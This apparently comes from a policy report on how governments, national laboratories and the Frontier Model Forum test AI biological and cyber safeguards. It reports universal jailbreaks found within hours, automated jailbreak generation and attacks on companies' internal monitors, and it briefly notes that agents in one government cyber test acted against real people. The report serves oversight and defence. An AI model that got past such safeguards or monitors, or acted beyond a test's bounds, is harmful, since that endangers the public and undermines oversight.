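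Time is a sensible measure because, unlike a fixed set of attempts, it allows for an attacker who learns from failure. But the comparison covers only two models, whose names and makers UK AISI withheld, and one lucky or unlucky search could change the ratio considerably. The testers may also have become more skilled between the two tests, which would make the ratio an underestimate of how much the safeguards improved.

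Seven hours is a short search for a determined group. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far more time, but one capable person can find a universal jailbreak and share it for others to reuse. How soon the developer notices and fixes the flaw may then matter more than how long the search took. Automation could also shorten the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems.

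UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The prohibited answers these attacks obtained were about as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute adds that whether a model answers is not by itself a measure of danger, because the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

Protection also differs widely between developers. Anyone could find basic jailbreaks that worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to break. UK AISI found this gap even when it compared two recent models on biological misuse alone. It attributes such gaps mainly to how much work and money a company puts into its defences, and to which of its models get the best defences. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition covering many kinds of misuse, capability explained only about 10% of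 the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

In the earlier example of three developers, an attacker's overall chance of success depended mostly on the developer with the weakest safeguards. UK AISI's findings suggest that safeguards in the real industry are similarly uneven, although the findings are not comparable failure rates. The institute did not name the models, so a customer or legislator could not tell which company most needed to improve.

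SecureBio, a private biosecurity research organisation, has been more open about whose models it tests. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests of models from ten developers, and SecureBio posts the scores on a public dashboard. The 542 questions range from the most dangerous topics to ordinary biology. Between early October and early November 2026 most scores barely changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to 57%. Testing only at launch would have missed that change. However, SecureBio measures how models respond to a fixed set of questions, whereas UK AISI measures how long they resist someone trying to defeat them.

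### Later rounds of testing

OpenAI's later models provide more evidence about the last step of the cycle, most of it from cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The company may have fixed the problem completely, but without a retest the public can rely only on the company's own account.

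OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing and repair with UK AISI. The testers could again read the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and the classifier's labels. They found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. The company published no UK AISI results for biology.

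The same card gives a before-and-after figure for cyber safeguards, which the biological work lacks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its best attack succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks at first and on none after further repairs. This is clear evidence that the repairs stopped that attack, but UK AISI's findings on the same family of models show that it proves little about other attacks. They also show why a company that tests on this scale can still benefit from outside testers.

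OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the company's next major model, reports biological safeguard tests by SecureBio, a private organisation. With its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The card's account of jailbreak testing has no section on UK AISI, unlike the account for GPT-5.6. SecureBio's figures allow a direct comparison between two models, which UK AISI's 2025 judgement did not, but they measure how often a model refuses, not how much effort it takes to get past its refusals.

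### More companies and more governments

CAISI has agreements with five leading developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

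The agreements allow CAISI to test in classified settings, and experts from across the US government can take part. This could address one of the gaps in a company's own knowledge, since officials can use intelligence about real weapons programmes without giving it to the developer. NIST says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or absent safeguards. Testing these models shows what they could do for an attacker who got past every protection, but not how hard that would be, so not every evaluation is a safeguard test. NIST did not break down the evaluations by subject or give any results.

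UK AISI also announced a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The Microsoft partnership explicitly covers safeguard tests. The two institutes evaluate some models together, most recently the cyber abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Other countries take part through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes. In February 2026 its members published areas of agreement on how to evaluate models, and in July they met in Seoul to continue that work. A joint international exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, but its public summary does not mention biology. The network has not yet published a joint test of biological safeguards. Common methods would make results from different countries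 easier to compare, but such a test would be harder to arrange because every additional institute would need access to material that companies now give to one or two.

### Companies can refuse access

In December 2025 UK AISI said that companies continued to cooperate because its evaluations were rigorous and relevant to real risks. Nine months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access beforehand. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release testing. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not receive new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

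It is unclear why Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI's pre-release testing. Anthropic had restricted the model to selected US organisations, but Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI tested the previous Mythos despite a similar restriction. In the meantime, agents in one of the institute's cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and tightened its controls, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its evaluation work could resume. Neither side has publicly linked that incident to Anthropic's decision. The Cabinet Office told the Financial Times that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

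If UK AISI misses a pre-release test, CAISI may still have tested the model, and UK AISI can examine the public version later. But a later test cannot prevent harm in the first weeks after release, and an ordinary account gives testers none of the inside information that made the 2025 work so productive. If access depends on goodwill, a company can also withdraw it when a model is most dangerous or a finding would be most embarrassing. No public evidence shows that either motive applied here.

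Government priorities can change, and the renegotiation of CAISI's agreements shows that a new administration can alter the terms on which the institute works. US policy on pre-release access may also affect what American companies will share with an ally.

### Who publishes the results

The public learned of UK AISI's favourable judgement in 2025 from OpenAI, the company being tested. In its own statement, the institute referred readers to the two companies' posts for the findings. The institute welcomed those posts, so it presumably accepted OpenAI's summary of its view. But OpenAI chose which results to describe, and readers could not compare its account with a full report from the testers.

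UK AISI has published separate cybersecurity evaluations of named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives combined or anonymous results in biology. There is good reason for the difference, since naming the model with the weakest biological safeguards would tell attackers which one to use. That reason is much weaker once the developer has fixed the flaw. The institute could then publish how long an attack took, or how often it succeeded, before and after the fix without saying how it worked. OpenAI's own cyber figures, 10% before the fix and none after, revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

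Publishing such a number would still carry some risk. A poor result after a repair would publicly reveal a weakness, though delaying publication by a few months would reduce this problem. A company that expected a poor result might also refuse the next test, and that risk would remain for as long as testing is voluntary.

### Whether lessons reach other developers

UK AISI worked on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards during the same months of 2025, so it is well placed to carry lessons between companies. The easiest way is for a tester who has learned how one company's filter fails to try the same idea on another's. The tester can then report the result to the second company as a new finding, without revealing where the idea came from. This probably happens to some extent, although neither company nor the institute has published an example.

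The institute also gives general advice based on its experience. In February 2025 it proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and in July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) states that its chemical and biological team shares findings directly with leading AI companies and allied governments. The paper does not say whether those findings include flaws in a particular company's safeguards.

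A direct warning to other developers would be the most useful form of sharing, but also the hardest for an institute to give. If UK AISI told Google DeepMind about a specific weakness in OpenAI's monitor, Google DeepMind could check its own system that day, but OpenAI might share less at the next test. OpenAI could solve this by agreeing in advance to warnings that leave out its name, but none of the published accounts mentions such an agreement.

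Even perfect warnings would help only developers who act on them. Two years after UK AISI began testing, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. The developers of those models could have learned about the attacks without confidential intelligence. If the institute is right that effort and money explain most of the gap between strong and weak safeguards, developers with weak safeguards need engineers and working tools more than they need further reports.

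If every company relies on one institute's ideas about how an attack might look, a weakness its staff do not consider can remain in every company's safeguards, even if separate teams built them. OpenAI's use of SecureBio and four private firms reduces that risk by bringing in testers with different habits and methods. However, those firms work under arrangements with the company whose model they test, so they do not give the public the same independence that a government body can offer.

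## National laboratories in threat modelling and safeguard design

Knowing what hostile groups have tried and where they got stuck helps designers decide what a biological safeguard should stop. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, and national laboratories, which are large research centres that work for the state, are among the few places where scientists can use it. The best known in the United States belong to the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

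### What the laboratories have that companies lack

Many laboratory staff hold security clearances, so they can read intelligence about weapons programmes and discuss it with the officials who collected it. The laboratories also have rooms and computers approved for secret work. Even a simple test may require these clearances and facilities, because a question precise enough to show whether a model knows something dangerous may be classified, as may the correct answer. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

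The laboratories also employ experimental biologists who know from practice which steps go wrong. A company can find such people elsewhere, and Anthropic ran its own small laboratory pilot in 2024. Classified knowledge is much harder to replace, because no company can buy it. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has both working biologists and cleared staff. It has also set up a group to study the risks of AI, as it explained when it announced its work with OpenAI (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024).

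### Turning secret knowledge into a test or a rule

Anthropic's two public threat models describe an attacker's training and resources without naming a group or a pathogen. That is enough to set a threshold for stronger protections, but engineers building a test or a filter need more detail, which the government usually wants to keep secret.

Scientists can test a model using a proxy, a harmless task about as difficult as the dangerous one. Suppose intelligence showed that a group had failed because nobody in it could master a delicate laboratory technique. Biologists could ask novices to learn an equally delicate technique from ordinary research, some with the model's help and some without. The model's developer would learn how much the model helps with that kind of skill, but not which group had failed or what it had failed to do.

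The threat model also determines what equipment participants get and what counts as success. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lone attacker with little skill or money. A fair test for that case would limit supplies and record only whether participants finished. For an attacker who needs a certain quantity of a product, the test should measure how much of a harmless substitute participants can make.

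Officials can write a list of indicators for a filter to detect. These are features of a conversation that suggest someone is working on a weapon. The list can leave out the intelligence that explains why each feature matters. This keeps the intelligence secret but makes the filter harder to maintain, since engineers who don't know the reason for an indicator may not recognise the same request in different words. The officials therefore need to check the finished filter and revise the list as threats change.

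### The Los Alamos experiment with OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) announced in July that it would work with Los Alamos to test how far its models could help people do practical biology. The company's earlier tests had used written answers, but describing a step is much easier than performing it with real samples. In the new experiment, experts and novices would carry out safe, standard tasks as proxies for more worrying ones. They would use the vision and voice features of GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, so that a beginner could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask what to do.

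OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, while Los Alamos designed and ran the experiment and paid for it from its own research budget. This gave the laboratory some financial independence from the company whose product it was studying.

In December 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results of a pilot with ten laboratory employees who had never done bench work. The participants had about three days to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a common kind of task in biological research. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

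| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in its favour at least as large as the one in the first row about 26% of the time. For each of the other two rows, the probability is 50%. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and describe the result only as consistent with uplift. Five months earlier, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) had stated that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors", a stronger claim than a study of ten people can support.

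The design also made it harder to detect a difference between the groups, because specialists helped participants who got stuck and the task was easy enough for most of the internet group to finish eventually. A task that almost nobody could complete without AI would be better, but finding one that also resembles a real attacker's work would take many trial runs.

The published study leaves out much of the original plan. It has no expert group, so its results cannot be used to compare how much a model helps trained scientists and beginners. In early trials, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video but dropped it because volunteers found it distracting and its instructions included pressing red buttons on machines that had none. The team reported these observations without success rates. OpenAI's o1 was about a year old when the results appeared, and the company had since released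 GPT-5.

Even so, the early trials were useful for designing safeguards. Unfamiliar equipment was a common source of trouble, so the researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating it. The paper does not report that OpenAI adopted this idea, and an obvious objection is that every new biology student needs the same instructions.

For a proper study, the researchers suggest an AI group about as large as the inverse of the probability that the attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group needs at least 100 people. If the model enables a rare success in 1% of cases, a group of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one success, compared with about 5% for a group of five. The rule is rough, but it shows that a small pilot can reveal little about a persistent attacker.

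Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should mainly record how people use the model and where they make mistakes, rather than try to prove statistically that uplift exists. This approach makes sense for someone designing a filter, who needs to know where to intervene, but it is less helpful to a company deciding whether to switch on stricter protections, because that is a yes-or-no decision. As a compromise, they propose that a consortium run one or more large experiments, identify where the model helps users, and turn those moments into automated tests that developers could run on each new model.

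### A nuclear filter built with a weapons agency

The clearest public example of a government weapons agency helping to design a safeguard concerns nuclear weapons rather than biology. After a year of red-teaming Claude, NNSA staff drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with the company. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier.

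NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. NNSA provided examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more and ran them through the classifier. NNSA then checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

In the published test the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Together these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If h is the harmful share, the missed prompts account for all the errors, so

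0.052 × h = 0.038, which gives h ≈ 0.73

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general, at the 95% confidence level.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because almost all real conversations are innocent. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch about 95 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The real false-alarm rate may well be lower, since most users never mention nuclear subjects. But when Anthropic applied the classifier to live conversations, it wrongly flagged some discussions of nuclear weapons prompted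 by news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as discussions of current events.

When it announced the classifier in August 2025, Anthropic was using it experimentally on a portion of Claude's traffic. The company's red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier, triggered it during routine tests. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming. Anthropic gave no detection rate for people who disguise what they want.

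Anthropic also committed to sharing its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. It did not say whether they would receive the trained classifier, the agency's list or only a description of the method. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also reported the sharing as a plan, and neither account names another company that had adopted the filter. There is good evidence that the partnership produced a working safeguard at Anthropic, but no evidence that it protected users elsewhere.

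A biological version would probably be harder to build. Governments have closely controlled nuclear weapons knowledge for decades, and few people have an innocent reason to ask for it. But biologists publish much of what an attacker would want to know, because doctors and vaccine researchers need it too. A list of indicators would still help where a government knows about a particular programme or method, but it would leave staff many more borderline cases to judge. It should be easier to reuse the division of work for biology than to match the accuracy figures.

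### TRAINS and the limits of secrecy

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to combine the knowledge of several agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The Department of Energy brought in ten of its laboratories. The members were to work together to develop tests, assess risks and red-team models in biology, chemistry, nuclear security and cyber security.

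In a March slide presentation, NIST (2026) named six members of TRAINS and listed passing findings to the government's national security community as one of the taskforce's goals. By May, NIST was counting participants from more than ten agencies. Neither NIST's announcement nor its May update reports a completed assessment, so outsiders can tell that the taskforce has grown but not whether it has improved any safeguards.

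CAISI, the body that chairs it, is in a weaker position. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and was informally reporting to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At the end of September it had a chemistry and biology team, but none of its teams were hiring (NIST, *Careers at CAISSI*). The centre still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on a draft about how to measure uplift.

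Senator Ted Budd (2026) objected in June to a reported order to stop the centre publishing its evaluations. He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing AI but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on Chinese models had helped businesses avoid insecure products. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that administration officials also declined to produce key documents about the wider testing scheme, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit.

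Some of this secrecy is justified, since a list of indicators would show an attacker what to avoid saying. But for the nuclear classifier, a company published how often the filter works while the government kept the indicators secret, and CAISI could take the same approach for biology. An error in a classified threat model could last for years, because the scientists most likely to notice it may not have clearance to read the model.

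Secrecy also tends to keep knowledge within one country. The centre employs only US citizens, and NNSA is a natural partner for American companies but not for a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Close allies can exchange some intelligence, but a developer in any other country would have to rely on its own government, which may know far less about biological weapons. The developers with the weakest safeguards may therefore be the least likely to benefit from the laboratories' knowledge.

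### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also bring government scientists and AI companies together. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first tasks as detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up work on vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. The announcement does not assign it the testing of models' safeguards, which remains with UK AISI. If the lab succeeds, it will limit the harm from outbreaks whether or not AI contributed to them.

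The lab will be an independent non-profit within a national initiative. That initiative also includes the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence; the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles disease outbreaks; and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. These bodies could give the lab's AI specialists a realistic picture of the threats Britain faces. The government has not said how much classified material the lab will handle or whether its staff will need clearance.

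The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models through Rosalind Biodefense, its programme for defensive research. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research but commits only to "look to provide" access to its models.

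Credits are useful to a lab that plans to run large models, but they cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. Their value also depends on prices that the companies set, and providing them probably costs the companies less than the headline figure. Stan adds that the announcement named no director, site or start date and gave no period over which the government would spend its £100 million, which leaves the annual budget unknown.

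A lab that builds its tools around two companies' models may also find it hard to switch suppliers or criticise the companies publicly. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has asked for influence over the lab's research, but the September reports about UK AISI show how quickly voluntary access can become uncertain. The government could reduce the lab's dependence by paying for some computing itself and making sure the lab's tools work with more than one supplier's models. It also hopes to attract philanthropic money.

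The lab could still contribute to safeguards indirectly. Its scientists will use some of the most capable models every day on real biological problems, so they may notice that a difficult task has become easy before formal testing shows it. UK AISI could use that information to update its threat models, although the government has not announced any arrangement for sharing it.

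## Information sharing between rival companies in the Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers can also warn one another directly, without waiting for a government tester to pass on what it has learned. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum reports that sharing information has improved its members' safeguards, but it has published no figures showing by how much.

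### Who belongs and who pays

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum shares information, identifies good safety practice and supports research. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must have the means to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute.

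These conditions make it easier for members to trust one another with sensitive material. They also tend to exclude developers with weak safeguards. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

The members fund the Forum through fees and supervise it through a board of their representatives, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. It does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of CAISI's annual budget. Companies may speak more freely to a body they control than to a regulator, but their control also makes it hard for that body to publish a finding that embarrasses one of them.

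### What the 2025 agreement covers

The Forum's staff spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. They also tried out the idea on material that companies were already publishing. When Anthropic released research on several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI released reports on misuse, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* followed on 28 March 2025. The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

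- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as a working jailbreak or a way of corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member can share what it knows about the people responsible.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons.

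The definition of a threat fits some kinds of biological misuse better than others. The platform in Anthropic's first case gave scientists access from countries where the company offers no service, so a report about it would clearly qualify. A scientist who has a valid account and asks questions that the classifier allows has not broken in or manipulated anything. Members might still treat that person as a threat, but the published wording doesn't settle whether the definition covers them. Anthropic has not said whether it used the Forum when it warned other labs about the platform.

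### How a report moves between companies

Suppose red-teamers at one member company find a universal jailbreak that gets past the company's biology classifier. The flaw falls under the first category, so the company may send it to other members through the Forum's private channel. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, confirmed in testimony to Congress in June that the channel was operating. An academic or a small developer outside the Forum cannot receive the report through this agreement.

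The Forum has not published the agreement behind its promises on confidentiality, intellectual property and antitrust law. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a report goes to all five other members or only to those the sender chooses, or what happens to a company that leaks a report.

In its May 2026 brief on information sharing, the Forum listed nine permitted uses of shared information, all confined to safety and security, so a recipient may not use a rival's report simply to build a better product. It may run a reported jailbreak against its own filter, write training examples that close a known gap, or improve its monitoring. It may also use the report in safety research, internal guidance or emergency planning.

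That boundary will sometimes be hard to enforce. A classifier with fewer false alarms is both safer to rely on and more attractive to paying customers. An engineer who has learned how a competitor's filter works also cannot forget it when moving to other work. The restriction probably works best against obvious abuses, such as passing a report to a sales team.

The Forum's public description includes no requirement that the recipient test the flaw, fix it by a deadline or tell the sender what happened. Outside researchers already complain about this kind of discretion. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave describes companies that listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has better access than most because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for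 many leading developers. Companies may consider a fellow member's report sooner, but they appear equally free to ignore it.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's channel is only one of the ways in which news of a flaw can travel. The May brief separates it from incident reporting and from incident response, the work of containing and repairing a problem once someone has identified it:

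| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, preferably before any harm | After a defined event, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | A company and the authority it must notify | The affected company, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment, repair and recovery |

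A single jailbreak could lead the company that found it to warn its peers, notify an authority if the event met the legal definition of an incident, and repair its own filter at the same time. Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum said at a NIST workshop that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

The Forum wants near misses and other minor warning signs to stay mostly in the voluntary channel. It worries that if telling a competitor about a near miss automatically creates a duty to tell a regulator, lawyers will advise companies to keep quiet. The Forum's members have an interest in making this argument because they would bear those duties, but the incentive it describes is real. Lawmakers could address it by basing the duty to report on what happened, whether or not the company had told anyone else.

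The Forum also cautions that reporting requirements do not provide the staff needed to act on the reports. The same caution applies to the Forum's own channel, because six companies can receive a warning within minutes and still take weeks to retrain their classifiers.

### What members have exchanged

The Forum first described the scheme in operation on 16 February 2026, reporting in its *Progress Update* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single warning because a company can run the whole collection against its filter after every update to check whether the change has reopened an old flaw. OpenAI used UK AISI's collection of jailbreaks in much this way.

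The members had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including documents on good practice for models' answers and datasets for testing them. This part of the scheme is the most relevant to biological filters, because dual-use questions are the hardest for filters to classify and companies may classify them differently.

Common test data would expose those differences, but might also spread a labelling mistake among the companies. If a shared dataset labelled as harmless the sort of grant application that Anthropic's classifier allowed in its third case, six companies could train or adjust their filters to let it through. Members could reduce this risk by having separate groups of biologists label the same prompts and closely reviewing any they disagree on.

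In February the Forum promised to say more about these resources later in the year. It also planned a trial of sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described that expansion as work in progress. As of 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list contained neither an announcement of the trial nor the dual-use resources, though it did include a July brief on testing models in several languages for biological and other severe risks.

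The resources may exist in private. The Forum said in February that some of its tools would be too sensitive to release publicly, and a trial with outsiders could begin without an announcement. But a developer outside the Forum could not tell from its public pages that there were any resources to request.

Two other biological test sets came from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the Forum's founding companies and several philanthropists support. SecureBio used a grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions combining text and images. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. Nemesys Insights, another grantee, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the end of 2025, these prompts were awaiting a review for information hazards. The virology test measures a model's knowledge rather than its safeguards,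 so a high score is a reason to want strong safeguards.

### Agreeing on how serious a flaw is

A company that learns of several jailbreaks needs to know which to fix first. In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating them, which it had been developing with partner companies. The Forum released its own version in November. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to rank security flaws.

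The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* has assessors score each jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The combined score determines the jailbreak's tier. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December.

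The scale applies only to cybersecurity. A biological version would be harder to calibrate, because testers can often check whether attack software runs, but judging how much an answer would help someone in a laboratory requires expert opinion or a long and expensive trial. Even a rough biological scale would let the Forum report how quickly its members fixed the most serious flaws without describing any of them.

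### How members describe risks together

Members also use the Forum to agree on which risks concern them. Forum staff consulted experts at the member companies and elsewhere about AI agents that operate specialised biological software. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which the Forum published on 31 July after these consultations, sorts the risks into two groups. Agents may lower the barriers to entry by letting people with less training use existing tools. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts design something more dangerous than they could before.

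The two groups closely resemble Anthropic's pair of threat models, so six competitors are at least using similar terms, which makes their tests easier to compare. In May 2025, the Forum had already described an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

In its July brief, the Forum also recommends separate monitoring for agents, because a system that watches a conversation may miss an agent whose worrying behaviour is spread across several tools and pieces of code. It says protections inside a biological tool are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because an agent may bypass them. For the riskier tasks, it suggests restricted access, extra authorisation, activity logs and human review.

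The Forum concludes that "no single entity" can manage these risks, which is fair when one company makes the agent, another makes the biological tool and a third runs the laboratory. A joint statement like this can align companies' thinking well before it changes their products, and most of the brief's recommendations are tentative. The Forum says developers "may be well-positioned" to test these combinations, but it sets no date for them to do so.

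### Whether sharing has improved safeguards

The Forum's strongest claim, made in its May brief, is that shared information "has led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The brief gives no example. The Forum has not published the number of reports, how many concerned biology, how long repairs took or how often a shared jailbreak still worked afterwards. No independent evaluator has published a check of the claim. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which compares AI companies' safety practices, cites the agreement in its evidence on industry sharing, but this shows only that the companies signed it.

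The claim is still plausible. The members gave their engineers real attacks to test against, and at least one of those attacks probably exposed a flaw at another company. It is much less certain how large the improvement was and whether it reached the companies that needed it most.

An outside test in July 2026 gives some reason for doubt. FAR.AI tried to make four leading models assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It succeeded with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but not with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google had by then belonged to the sharing agreement for sixteen months. There was no earlier measurement to compare with, so Gemini might have done even worse without the Forum's help, but membership had not brought the companies to the same standard.

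Alongside the results, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use. If these defences would close much of the gap, that would support UK AISI's view that the gap comes mainly from effort and money.

The Forum could test its own claim fairly easily. When a member shares a jailbreak, each recipient could try it on its own model that day and again after 30 days. Suppose the attack worked on four of the five recipients' models at first and on one of them a month later. Some of that drop might come from fixes the companies would have made anyway, so the Forum would need to compare it with what happened to similar flaws before the agreement. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the totals.

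### What cybersecurity sharing has shown

Computer security companies have exchanged warnings for decades, and their experience suggests that the main difficulty is getting participants to contribute. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn found that sharing can give firms better security for less money, but that without some further incentive each firm will try to benefit from the others' spending while withholding its own information.

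An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose preparing a report places a burden of 3 units on the sender, in staff time and the risk of embarrassment, and is worth 2 units to each of the five other members. If all six companies send one report, each gains 5 × 2 − 3 = 7. A company that sends nothing while the others contribute gains 10. If every company withholds its report for this reason, they all gain zero.

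The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme had a similar problem. Since 2016 it has let companies and public agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses. A 2020 review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that few participants were contributing their own indicators, and that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A second review, in 2024, found that the volume of shared indicators had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal contributor had stopped sending them.

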